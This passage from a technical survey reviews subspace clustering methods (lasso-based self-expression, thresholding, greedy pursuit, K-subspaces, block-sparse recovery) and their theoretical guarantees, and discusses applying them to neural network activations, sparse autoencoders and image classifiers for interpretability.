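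Soltanolkotabi and colleagues recommend a λ of about $1/\sqrt d$ for a point in a d-dimensional subspace. The coefficients that reproduce a noiseless point exactly have an ℓ1 norm of about $\sqrt d$, so their penalty is about $\lambda\sqrt d$. The lasso starts to return a shorter, less exact combination when this penalty is comparable to the squared length of the point, which is 1. Since d is unknown, they first find the smallest ℓ1 norm that brings the error down to twice the noise level. In their simulations this norm is about $\sqrt d/4$, so dividing 0.25 by it gives roughly the recommended λ.

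They tested $\lambda = 1/\sqrt d$ on 22 random subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space, with dimensions from 10 to 200 that added up to 2,200. The noise was 0.3 times as long as the signal. The 600 points they tested had no links to points in other subspaces and about $d/2$ links to points in their own.

Their theorem covers random points on fixed subspaces, with Gaussian noise whose typical length is σ times that of the signal. With high probability there are no wrong links if σ is below a fixed constant, each subspace has enough points per dimension, and the normalized affinity is at most $\kappa/\log N$ for another constant κ. For larger σ, the limit on the affinity falls to

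$$\frac{\kappa}{\log N} - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n\log N}}.$$

The noise term contains $\sqrt{d/n}$ because random noise spreads evenly over all n dimensions, and only about that fraction of its length falls within a given d-dimensional subspace. For a plane in a 2,000-dimensional space, the fraction is about 3%. However, the bound on the probability of failure includes a term $6e^{-\gamma d}$, where γ is a fixed constant. This term does not shrink with more data and is largest when d is small, so the theorem is much weaker for planes than for high-dimensional subspaces.

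Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, also allow noise that an adversary has chosen. If every subspace has inradius r and incoherence μ (computed with a dual direction adapted to noise), a suitable λ exists whenever no point has moved by more than

$$\delta = \frac{r\,(r-\mu)}{2+7r}.$$

Without noise, r only had to be larger than μ, but now the size of the gap between them also determines how much noise is tolerable. Even in the best case, with r at 1 and μ at 0, the noise can be at most a ninth of a point's length.

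Random noise is much less harmful, because in a high-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. The table shows the results of applying both of Wang and Xu's theorems to two planes in a 2,000-dimensional space. Each plane contains 71 evenly spaced points of length 1, and the two principal angles between the planes are equal. The guarantee for random noise holds with probability at least 93%.

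| Angle between the planes | Tolerated length of arbitrary noise | Tolerated length of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| 60° | 0.055 | 0.31 |
| 30° | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 10° | 0.002 | 0.01 |

When the points are random too, Wang and Xu's guarantee allows noise of length up to about $n^{1/4}/\sqrt d$ times one minus the normalized affinity, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The corresponding limit from Soltanolkotabi and colleagues has a constant in place of $n^{1/4}/\sqrt d$. Wang and Xu's limit is therefore higher for subspace dimensions $d$ below about $\sqrt n$, which is 45 when $n = 2{,}000$, and it can allow noise longer than the signal.

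Wang and Xu point out that data on faces and moving objects don't fit the assumption of evenly scattered points, because they spread much more in some directions of each subspace than in others. Their theorem for arbitrary noise doesn't need that assumption. It also allows different splits of the data into subspace and noise, such as treating a face's few strongest directions as the subspace and the rest as noise. The guarantee holds if at least one split meets the theorem's condition, even if nobody knows which one.

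### Linking points by their dot products

The lasso solves a separate problem for every point, with all the other points as variables. A method that needs less computation links each point to the q others whose dot products with it are largest in absolute value, then applies spectral clustering. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (Heckel and Bölcskei, 2013) introduced and analyzed this method. It works when points from the same subspace tend to have larger dot products with each other than with points from different subspaces.

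Without noise, Heckel and Bölcskei prove that the final clustering has no errors if the subspaces meet only at the origin and each has enough points. This is stronger than a guarantee of no wrong links, and it applies to planes, since points that fill a circle densely enough have all their nearest neighbors on the same circle. But the proof requires q to be more than $6(12\pi)^{d-1}\log n_{\max}$, where $n_{\max}$ is the number of points on the largest subspace. The factor in front of the logarithm is 226 for planes and about 24 trillion for nine-dimensional subspaces. They think this growth comes from their method of proof, because the necessary q did not grow this way in their simulations.

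With Gaussian noise, they guarantee only that there are no wrong links, provided that

$$\frac{\text{aff}}{\sqrt d} + \frac{\sigma(1+\sigma)}{\sqrt{\log N}}\sqrt{\frac dn} \le \frac{1}{15\log N}.$$

For 1,000 points in a 2,000-dimensional space, this allows σ up to 0.53 if the points lie on perpendicular planes, but only up to 0.07 if the subspaces are 200-dimensional. The condition on affinity is very strict, because even without noise, two planes with equal principal angles must be within about half a degree of perpendicular. Subspaces may share a direction, but with 1,000 points, each subspace then needs more than 10,000 dimensions.

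The lasso's guarantees have much the same form, so the theory gives little reason to use the method that takes more computation. In Heckel and Bölcskei's experiments, though, sparse subspace clustering was more often the more accurate of the two.

### Greedy search

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds a sparse combination one point at a time. It picks the point with the largest absolute dot product with the target, finds the combination of the points picked so far that best approximates the target, and subtracts that combination from the target to get the residual. It then picks the point most aligned with the residual and repeats the fit and subtraction, continuing until the residual is small enough or a set number of steps has passed.

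For Monday on the seven-day circle, Thursday and Friday tie for the first step. If the algorithm takes Thursday, Tuesday and Saturday tie for the second, and taking Tuesday gives

$$\text{Monday} = -0.802 \times \text{Thursday} + 0.445 \times \text{Tuesday}.$$

The ℓ1 norm is 1.25, above the minimum of 1.11, but both points are in the right plane, which is all that clustering requires.

*Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) proves that greedy search never links points from different subspaces if the data is noiseless and the subspaces are independent. The search may pick points from other subspaces along the way, but their coefficients are zero once the residual reaches zero. If the subspaces aren't independent, the condition for avoiding wrong links is like the one for ℓ1 minimization, with the directions of the residuals in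 place of the dual directions. Each point has one dual direction but up to d residuals, so the greedy condition is usually harder to meet.

They compared the two methods on handwritten digits, which they first converted to 500 features each, and on the Extended Yale B faces.

| Data | Accuracy with ℓ1 minimization | Time | Accuracy with greedy search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 digits | 85.6% | 13,605 s | 91.3% | 761 s |
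| Faces of 10 people | 91.9% | 228 s | 86.1% | 8 s |
| Faces of 38 people | 69.0% | 1,851 s | 77.6% | 109 s |

On the digit images, greedy search put 33% of its coefficient weight on images of other digits, compared with 16% for ℓ1 minimization, but still produced better clusters. A smaller share of weight on other digits therefore does not always mean better clusters.

When the data are noisy, it is important to stop the greedy search at the right time. After about d steps, the chosen points account for nearly all of the part of the target that lies in its own subspace. The residual is then mostly noise, so further steps add points from other subspaces. Tschannen and Bölcskei (2016) show in *Noisy Subspace Clustering via Matching Pursuits* that a fixed number of steps works only if one knows d fairly well. If one knows the noise level instead, one can stop when the residual falls to about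 that level, which adapts the number of steps to each subspace. When neither is known, they recommend five to ten steps, which is too many for a two-dimensional subspace.

They also studied plain matching pursuit, which subtracts only the projection onto the latest point and may pick the same point again. Each step needs less computation, and extra steps add fewer wrong points because they mostly return to points already chosen. Their theorems for both algorithms hold under substantial Gaussian noise, but only for at most d/10 chosen points per target. For planes, this limit is less than one, so the theorems do not apply. *Provable Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering using Greedy Neighbor Selection* (2020) gives conditions that hold for any noise below a known size, random or not.

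### K-subspaces when subspaces are close

K-subspaces, which alternates between assigning points and refitting subspaces, has the loosest condition on affinity. Wang and colleagues allow a normalized affinity of up to 1/2 for any number of points N, while the limits for the other methods shrink as N grows. With a good enough initialization, the bound on the labeling error after t rounds shrinks by a factor $\kappa_1^{2^t-1}$, with $\kappa_1$ below 1. If $\kappa_1$ were 1/2, the factors after the first four rounds would be 1/2, 1/8, 1/128 and 1/32,768, so few rounds are enough. The algorithm can also find each subspace's dimension from the largest gap in its PCA eigenvalues.

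The theorem assumes noiseless data and does not cover planes when N is large. Wang and colleagues report the best of ten runs for each method on real images. K-subspaces reached 97.8% on the MNIST digits in 31 seconds, while sparse subspace clustering ran out of memory on a machine with 180 gigabytes. K-subspaces did worse on the Yale faces, at 71.5% against 82.8%.

### One subspace in several pieces

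Even without links between subspaces, the points in one subspace can form several disconnected groups, which spectral clustering then reports as separate clusters. *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Nasihatkon and Hartley, 2011) examines when this can happen with ℓ1 minimization. It assumes that the points are in general position, which means roughly that no d points from a d-dimensional subspace lie in a lower-dimensional one. Each point then has exactly d neighbors.

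In a plane, the graph is always connected. The proof includes the negative of every point, since coefficients can be negative. Each point then lies on an arc between its two neighbors. Moving repeatedly from a point to its left neighbor eventually leads around the circle, so the arcs of one connected piece cover the whole circle. A second piece would have arcs overlapping these, but Nasihatkon and Hartley prove that two points whose arcs overlap must be neighbors, so there is only one piece. The seven weekdays, for example, form a single loop: Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and back to Monday.

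A longer argument with triangles on a sphere gives the same result for three dimensions. The result fails in higher dimensions, where Nasihatkon and Hartley construct a counterexample even for points in general position. However, Tschannen and Bölcskei note that if a subspace's points are concentrated on two smaller subspaces, it is reasonable either to split them into two clusters or to keep them in one.

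A plane can also be split into several clusters if its points are not in general position. Twelve months at equal steps around a circle form six opposite pairs. The representation of January with the smallest ℓ1 norm is −1 times July, so ℓ1 minimization links each month only to its opposite and splits the year into six clusters. If July moves by one degree, January also links to a month next to January or July, but that coefficient is only about 0.03 in size, compared with 0.97 for July. Spectral clustering may still cut a link that weak, and the lasso could remove it altogether.

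The simplest remedy is to require more links. With five neighbors per point, Heckel and Bölcskei's method links each month to its opposite and to the four months 30° from either one, which connects the whole circle. The elastic net instead adds a squared penalty to the ℓ1 norm, which spreads the coefficients over more points but increases the risk of wrong links.

One can also repair the clusters afterwards by merging pieces that span the same subspace. This works for noiseless points in general position because every piece contains a point and its d neighbors, so it spans the whole subspace. It doesn't help with the pairs of months, because each pair spans only a line. For noisy data, Tschannen and Bölcskei cite a post-processing procedure that provably gives the correct clusters under certain conditions. Wang and Xu found that connectivity is rarely a problem in practice, but proving this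 for noisy data in general was still an open question when they wrote.

### Neural versions

Self-expression needs flat subspaces, so it is natural to try to flatten curved data first. In *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks* (2017), Ji and colleagues do this with an autoencoder and an extra layer, which learns to write each code $z_i$ (the encoder's output for the point $x_i$) in terms of the other codes. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus

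$$\alpha\,\|C\| + \beta \sum_i \Big\|z_i - \sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij} z_j\Big\|^2,$$

where C is the matrix of coefficients, α and β are weights, and the norm can be ℓ1 or another.

Haeffele, You and Vidal (2020), in *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering*, argue that this kind of problem is ill-posed, partly because the self-expression error depends on the scale of the codes. If the encoder halves every code and the decoder doubles it again, the reconstruction is unchanged but the error falls to a quarter. A flexible network can repeat this to make the error arbitrarily small, even if all the coefficients are zero and the codes contain no subspaces.

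Forcing all codes to have length 1 removes that solution but allows another. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients for such a code is at least 1, and it equals 1 when another code is identical. A network can therefore do best by moving the codes together in pairs, even if the paired points have nothing in common, as long as the decoder can still tell them apart by tiny differences. This is a serious objection for interpretability, because training could create a plane among the codes that doesn't exist in the original activations.

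### A million activations

Self-expression over N points has one coefficient for every ordered pair, so a million activations give $10^{12}$ coefficients, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Nearly all of them should be zero. With ten nonzero coefficients per activation, storing only those ten million and their positions takes about 80 megabytes.

Sparse storage does not by itself save time. If activations have 2,000 dimensions, comparing every pair among a million points takes about $2\times10^{15}$ multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do that in minutes, so linking points by their dot products is feasible. Greedy search needs about one such pass per step. Tschannen and Bölcskei suggest using hashing to find well-aligned points without checking every pair. Solving a million lasso problems takes much longer. If the times that You and colleagues measured on 6,000 digits grew with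 the square of the number of points, a million points would take eight months with greedy search and 12 years with ℓ1 minimization. Faster hardware and software would shorten both, but You and colleagues' largest test had only 100,000 points.

Spectral clustering also needs about one eigenvector per cluster, so dividing a million activations into 10,000 clusters requires a table of $10^{10}$ numbers, or 40 gigabytes. K-subspaces doesn't use the graph, and its computation per round is proportional to N. Comparing a million activations with 1,000 planes takes about $4\times10^{12}$ multiplications, 500 times fewer than comparing all pairs.

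Neural versions have the same difficulty with the coefficient matrix, because their extra layer must represent each code using the entire data set. *A mini-batch training strategy for deep subspace clustering networks* (2025) redesigns that layer to allow training in small batches.

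## Activations as sums of several subspaces

An activation probably combines vectors from several subspaces, unlike a video track or a face image. In a French email about a deadline on a Tuesday in March, the activation for "mardi" may be a sum of vectors for the weekday, the month, the language and the kind of text, each in its own subspace. Subspace clustering would assign the activation to only one of these subspaces.

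Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compare the two models of data in an appendix. Subspace clustering assumes that

$$x_i = U_{\ell(i)}\, z_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the label of point i, the columns of $U_{\ell(i)}$ span its subspace, $z_i$ holds its coordinates there and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. Bhalla and colleagues instead use a sum over the active features, as Engels and colleagues do, in which each term lies on the feature's manifold, a curved shape such as the weekday circle. They do not claim that networks follow this model exactly.

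If activations are sums of features from several subspaces, self-expression cannot use only points from one subspace, because the coefficients have to reproduce every active feature at once. Each point also has no single cluster label to recover. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that one should cluster dictionary entries, such as the decoder directions of an SAE, instead of activations.

### Adding two circles

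Take a four-dimensional space with the weekdays on a unit circle in the plane of the first two coordinates and the months on a unit circle in the plane of the last two. If every point were either a day or a month, self-expression would never link the two kinds, since the planes are perpendicular. Now let every activation be a day plus a month, which gives 84 points. The representation of "Monday in January" with the smallest ℓ1 norm is

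$$\begin{aligned}\text{Mon}+\text{Jan} ={}& 0.225\,[(\text{Mon}+\text{Feb}) + (\text{Mon}+\text{Dec})]\\ &- 0.305\,[(\text{Thu}+\text{Jul}) + (\text{Fri}+\text{Jul})],\end{aligned}$$

at a cost of 1.06. Two of the four points share the day, and the two with larger coefficients share neither the day nor the month.

By symmetry, every other point has a solution of the same form. Links between neighboring months join all the points with the same day, and the other links join different days, so the graph connects all 84 points. The method therefore returns one cluster spanning all four dimensions instead of two planes.

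With more active features, self-expression needs more terms, because any other activation that contains Monday also contains features that the first activation lacks, and further terms have to cancel them. The features other than the weekday are too large to treat as noise under Wang and Xu's guarantee, which allowed random noise of only 0.53 times a point's length for two perpendicular planes in 2,000 dimensions. If 20 features are active with equal lengths and nearly perpendicular vectors, the other 19 add up to a vector about 4.4 times as long as the weekday's. They are also not random noise, because they recur in other activations and self-expression can use them.

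Cluster centers do not solve the problem either. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, centers that closely cover their sums lie at a distance from each separate manifold. In the example, a center close to one of the 84 sums is about 1 away from the weekday circle, because it includes a month vector of length 1. Covering the sums also takes more centers, 7 × 12 = 84 instead of the 7 + 12 = 19 needed to describe the circles separately. For 20 circles with seven points each, there are about $8 \times 10^{16}$ sums.

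### Counting the possible sums

Formally, a sum of subspaces is still a union of subspaces. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, point out that if each data point adds up contributions from k out of m subspaces, it lies in one of $\binom{m}{k}$ larger subspaces, one for each choice of k. With 10,000 features and 20 active at a time, the number of choices is

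$$\binom{10{,}000}{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{61}.$$

If the features are planes, each of the larger subspaces has 40 dimensions. Self-expression needs at least 41 activations from the same 40-dimensional subspace to work there, but even a trillion activations would almost never include two with the same 20 features. The larger subspaces also overlap heavily, since two that differ in one feature share 38 of their 40 dimensions. Looking for the 10,000 planes that generate all of these subspaces is far more practical.

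Clustering an SAE's decoder directions instead of activations can restore the one-label model, in which each point belongs to a single subspace. If an SAE has one decoder direction for each weekday, and all seven lie only in the weekday plane, self-expression could link them. There are also fewer pairs to compare, about half a billion for 32,768 directions compared with 500 billion for a million activations.

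But geometry is not always enough to group the directions. If the SAE has only two perpendicular directions for the weekday plane, the angle between them is the same as for many unrelated pairs, so one has to check which directions are active on the same inputs. Grouping also depends on a good dictionary, because a direction that mixes two features has no correct label.

### Finding the active subspaces

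Suppose we already know the dictionary, which has a matrix $D_g$ of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace g. The remaining task is to find which subspaces are active in a given activation and where the activation lies in each. This is called block-sparse recovery in signal processing. The coefficients are grouped into blocks $z_g$, one per subspace. Only a few blocks may be nonzero, but the numbers inside a nonzero block can take any values.

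Fel and colleagues derive the matching objective from a simple prior, in which each feature is usually off and, when on, is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball. With Gaussian noise, the most probable coefficients minimize

$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nonzero blocks}).$$

Each active feature adds a penalty λ, which is larger for rarer features, but its position within its subspace adds no penalty. An SAE's penalty instead counts single directions, so a point in a plane incurs twice the penalty if it needs two of them.

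Minimizing this objective exactly is NP-hard in general. Eldar and Mishali replace the number of blocks with the sum of their lengths,

$$\min_z\ \sum_g \|z_g\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x = \sum_g D_g z_g,$$

which standard software can solve efficiently. Moving around the weekday circle leaves this cost unchanged. The ordinary ℓ1 norm of the coordinates would vary from 1 on an axis to 1.41 halfway between the axes, so it would favor some days over others for no good reason.

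A small example of theirs shows how knowing the blocks helps. The dictionary has three planes in a four-dimensional space, with two directions for each plane. One vector can be written either as a combination of both directions from the second plane or as a combination of one direction from the first plane and one from the third. Both descriptions use two directions, so counting directions doesn't distinguish them, but counting planes favors the first description because it uses one plane instead of two.

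### The coherence condition

The coherence μ of a dictionary of subspaces is the largest absolute cosine between two unit vectors from different subspaces. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, proved that s active subspaces are always recoverable from a noiseless sum if

$$s < \frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

The paper's formula looks different because it divides the coherence by the block size. The result applies to both the minimization above and a block version of orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the subspace onto which the residual has the longest projection.

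The condition for the greedy method follows from bounding the activation's projections onto active and inactive subspaces. Let a be the length of the longest of the s active contributions. The activation's projection onto that contribution's subspace has length at least $a - (s-1)\mu a$, because each of the other active features can cancel at most μa. Its projection onto an inactive subspace has length at most $s\mu a$. So the first pick is correct if $1 - (s-1)\mu > s\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The residual is still a sum of vectors from the same s subspaces, so the argument also covers every later step. The residual is also perpendicular to the subspaces already picked, so the method never picks one twice and finishes within s steps.

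With 20 active features, μ must be below 1/39, or about 0.026, so every pair of subspaces must be within 1.5° of perpendicular. Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so about one in ten pairs of random directions exceeds the limit. Two random planes exceed it more often, because their coherence is the largest cosine over all pairs of directions with one from each plane.

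| Active features | Coherence must be below | Random pairs of directions above the limit | Random pairs of planes above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.111 | almost none | almost none |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.026 | 10% | 55% |
| 40 | 0.013 | 42% | 94% |

The condition depends on the closest pair in the whole dictionary. Among the 50 million pairs formed by 10,000 random planes, the closest typically has a coherence of about 0.10, so the theorem covers at most five active features.

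A better arrangement of the subspaces would help only a little. For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.0146, according to a lower bound that Eldar and colleagues cite, so the theorem can cover at most 34 active directions. Several SAEs of this size, which Bhalla and colleagues trained on 4,096-dimensional activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, use 64 to 256 directions at a time. A similar calculation for 10,000 planes gives a coherence of at least 0.020 and a limit of 25 active planes. In general, the number of active features that the theorem covers cannot grow faster than about the square root of the dimension.

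*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) assumes the same inequality in its model of language-model activations. The model allows activations to be sums of vectors from several subspaces, but the inequality restricts it to cases with few active features or unusually well-separated subspaces.

A dictionary that violates the condition can still work well, because the theorem's guarantee has to hold for every set of s active subspaces and every choice of coefficients, including those where interference is worst. One pair of nearby planes is enough to violate the condition for the whole dictionary, even if neither plane is active in a given activation. The coefficients may also be unique when the theorem doesn't apply. Eldar and Mishali show that an activation's decomposition into s active subspaces is unique if any 2s subspaces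 in the dictionary are independent. For planes in general position in 4,096 dimensions, this holds for up to 1,024 active planes.

Uniqueness does not provide an efficient method, however, and it does not cover noise. For that, Eldar and Mishali require any 2s blocks to approximately preserve length:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \Big\|\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

If δ is below 0.414, minimizing the sum of block lengths gives exact recovery when there is no noise. With noise, the error is at most a constant times the length of the noise vector, and the constant is 8.5 at δ = 0.2. Random dictionaries with enough dimensions have δ below 0.414 with very high probability, but checking this for a given dictionary is NP-hard in general.

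### Typical sets of active features

Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank (2013), in *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression*, ask what happens for most sets of active subspaces instead of all of them. They prove that for a dictionary whose subspaces are well spread out, the number of active subspaces can grow almost in proportion to the dimension, up to the order of

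$$\frac{n}{b \log p},$$

where n is the dimension of the space, b the dimension of each subspace and p the total number of directions. For 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, this expression is about 207, compared with the earlier limit of 25.

The coherence still has to be below a threshold, but below it, the number of recoverable features depends mainly on two other quantities. One is the average squared closeness of a subspace to all the others. The other is the spectral norm of the dictionary, whose square is

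$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \sum_j (v \cdot \phi_j)^2,$$

where the $\phi_j$ are all its directions. This is large when many features lean toward a common direction v. A few close pairs are therefore much less harmful than a direction that thousands of features partly share. The experiments of Bajwa and colleagues agree with this. They used 500 ten-dimensional blocks in an 858-dimensional space and raised the spectral norm of random dictionaries by different amounts. Recovery depended strongly on the spectral norm and hardly at all on the closeness of individual directions.

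The figure of 207 leaves out an unspecified constant, though, so it is not a guarantee. The proof requires 48 log p times the coherence to be below 1/4. For 10,000 planes, the coherence would have to be below about 0.0005, which is impossible in 4,096 dimensions. The theorem helps explain how recovery scales, but it does not apply to a dictionary of this size.

The theorem also assumes that every set of s features is equally likely. Real text violates this assumption because weekdays and months often appear together in dates. The coefficients must be positive and negative equally often, and the direction of one active block must be independent of the directions of the others. Coordinates within a block may depend on each other, so the theorem allows circular features.

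### Learning the subspaces

All these results assume a known dictionary. Without superposition, one way to learn the dictionary is independent subspace analysis, which splits the coordinates into independent groups. According to Fel and colleagues, Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied this method to natural images in 2000 and obtained subspaces that reproduce a property of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark stripes fall.

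Looking for independent subspaces can separate the two circles that self-expression merges. If every day of the week is equally common in every month, the first two coordinates are independent of the last two. Neither circle can be split into smaller independent parts, so the uniqueness result that Theis sketched implies that the weekday plane and the month plane are the only correct answer. Gaussian features are an exception because two of equal variance form a round cloud, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data.

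The method requires that features not be in superposition and that they be independent, including in when they are active. If dates often activate the weekday and month features together, their planes are no longer strictly independent, and the method may put them in one four-dimensional group.

Block-sparse dictionary learning allows more features than dimensions. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) presents a method that learns the directions and their grouping into blocks together, and lets each data point combine several blocks. The user must supply the number of active blocks and the largest block size.

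The algorithm starts from K-SVD, a standard method for learning single directions that give sparse combinations. It then alternates between two steps:

1. It writes every data point as a sparse combination of directions and compares the sets of data points on which different directions are active. It merges the two groups whose sets have the most points in common, then repeats this until no merge fits within the size limit.
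2. It chooses the active blocks for each data point by greedy search. For each block, it takes the data points that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other blocks, and replaces the block's directions with the strongest principal directions of the remainder.

Updating a whole block at once finds the two strongest directions of the plane, while updating each direction separately can leave both on the same line.

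Rosenblum and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial data points in 30 dimensions. The dictionary had 20 random three-dimensional blocks, for a total of 60 dimensions, and each data point combined two blocks. Without noise, the algorithm recovered 93% of the blocks, while K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary. The same algorithm also failed when given a fixed, arbitrary grouping, so learning the grouping was essential.

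With four or more active blocks, the algorithm no longer did better than K-SVD. The main difficulty seems to be learning the directions. When Rosenblum and colleagues supplied the true directions and left only the grouping unknown, the merging step grouped them perfectly with up to five active blocks. This is well beyond the coherence condition, which covers only one active block for random subspaces in so few dimensions. K-SVD also reconstructed the data better when the signal had less than about ten times the power of the noise. In further tests that included two-dimensional blocks, the algorithm recovered a smaller share of the dictionary, which is discouraging for finding planes such as the weekday plane.

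Merging directions that are active together can also give the wrong groups. For example, it could put latitude and longitude in one block. Conversely, if the initial dictionary has a separate direction for each weekday, the merging step is unlikely to group them, because they are rarely active on the same data point.

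## Subspace clustering in image classifiers

At least two research groups have applied subspace clustering directly to the activations of image classifiers, networks trained to name what a picture shows. One group used one vector per image, and the other used one vector per small region of an image.

### Graphs of whole images

In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) used self-expression to compare the layers of a network. They fed N images to the network, recorded each image's activation at one layer, and used the lasso to write every activation as a sparse combination of the others. This produces a graph linking the images, whose edge weights form an N-by-N matrix however many neurons the layer has, so layers of different sizes are easy to compare. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at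 every position in an image, and had been trained to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

To measure how strongly a graph links images of the same class, Saini and colleagues computed its modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between images i and j, $k_i$ is the total weight at image i, m is the total weight of all edges, and δ is 1 if the two images have the same class and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight one would expect if edges ignored the classes. With ten equal classes, Q is about 0 if edges do ignore them and 0.9 if every edge joins two images of the same class.

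Modularity rose with depth, meaning that in later layers more of each image's links went to images of its own class. During training, modularity leveled off sooner in early layers than in late ones. Comparing each layer's graph during training with its final graph also showed early layers settling first. However, this order was even clearer when Saini and colleagues used plain dot products between activations, so self-expression isn't needed to see it.

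They also used the graph of the last convolutional layer to classify test images, assigning each image to the class to which it had the greatest total edge weight.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the graph's labels | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 93.5% |

The graph can reflect the network's mistakes. One network confidently classified an image of a cat as a bird, and the image's strongest links in the graph were to birds, followed by airplanes and then cats.

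Saini and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that networks move classes into separate subspaces. That is possible, but the last convolutional layer feeds the classifier, so training pushes the classes apart there anyway. Compact groups of nearby points would also produce links within classes. A vote among each image's nearest neighbors would be a useful comparison.

In a follow-up, Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, replaced the lasso with low-rank subspace clustering, which has a direct solution. For noiseless data the coefficient matrix is $VV^\top$, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors of the activation matrix with nonzero singular values. If two layers have ranks $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and singular vectors $v_i$ and $w_j$, the similarity of their matrices is

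$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{\rho_1}\sum_{j=1}^{\rho_2}(v_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

When the ranks are equal, this is the squared normalized affinity between the subspaces spanned by the two sets of vectors. It weights all the singular vectors equally, whereas a comparison based on dot products gives most of the weight to the few with the largest singular values.

This makes the measure more sensitive to weaker directions. When the researchers deleted weak principal components from a layer, the fall in low-rank similarity closely tracked the change in a linear classifier's accuracy, with average correlations between −0.93 and −0.96. The averages for the measure based on dot products were between −0.44 and −0.62. The researchers also assigned each image to the class whose activations best reconstructed that image's activation. This method's accuracy rose and fell across layers with that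 of a trained linear classifier, even in networks trained with half of the labels randomized.

### Concepts as subspaces

In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) treated each position in a convolutional layer's grid as a separate data point, represented by a vector of F numbers. A single vector for the whole image would have combined everything in the picture. With a 14-by-14 grid, one image supplies 196 points, and the 128 images they typically used for a class supply about 20,000 after subsampling. Most of the images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

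They define a concept as a low-dimensional subspace of this F-dimensional space. To find the concepts for police vans, for example, they take vectors from images of police vans and use the elastic net to write each as a combination of the others. They discard as outliers the vectors whose coefficients have an ℓ1 norm above the 75th percentile, then recompute the coefficients for the rest. They group the remaining vectors with spectral clustering and use PCA to find a basis for each group, choosing the number of principal components with a standard heuristic.

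The method finds a concept in a new image by computing the angle between the concept's subspace and the vector at each position. Stretching the grid of angles to the size of the image gives a map of where the concept appears. A position counts as part of the concept if its angle is below the median angle for the cluster's members, a strict threshold that excludes about half of the vectors that defined the concept.

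A separate attribution method, applied to the marked region, estimates how relevant a concept is to the network's decision. This can be either Integrated Gradients, which assigns each pixel a share of the network's output that can be summed over the region, or PredDiff, which replaces the region with plausible alternatives and measures how much the prediction changes. Across 42 classes, the two methods ranked concepts in nearly the same order. Both measure the importance of the image region rather than the effect of changing the activation within the subspace.

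For basketball images, the method found concepts for shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. PCA on the same vectors, with each principal component treated as a concept, gave less coherent regions and no concept for the ball. The difference was smaller for golden retriever images, which vary less, although PCA split the nose into two concepts.

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared their method with ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments, clusters the segments' activations and represents each concept by one direction. They removed concepts from images in order of relevance, filled in the gaps with an inpainting algorithm and measured the network's accuracy. Removing the same share of pixels lowered accuracy more with their concepts than with ACE's. But ACE also chooses regions and ranks concepts differently, so the extra dimensions may not explain the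 result. In another test, they kept only the first principal component of each cluster and found that these single directions were still somewhat useful as concepts. Part of the advantage over PCA therefore seems to come from clustering the vectors first.

The number of concepts also affects the conclusions. The comparison used five concepts per class, although the largest eigenvalue gap for police vans in the VGG16 network indicated only two. With five, ResNet50 had a concept for emergency lights and VGG16 did not, so the two networks seemed to use different strategies. But with more than five concepts, VGG16 also had one for emergency lights.

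### A sum of concepts

Their next method splits each vector among all the concepts instead of only measuring its angle to each one. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) find the subspaces as before, then write a new vector φ as

$$\phi = \phi^1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{K} + \phi^\perp,$$

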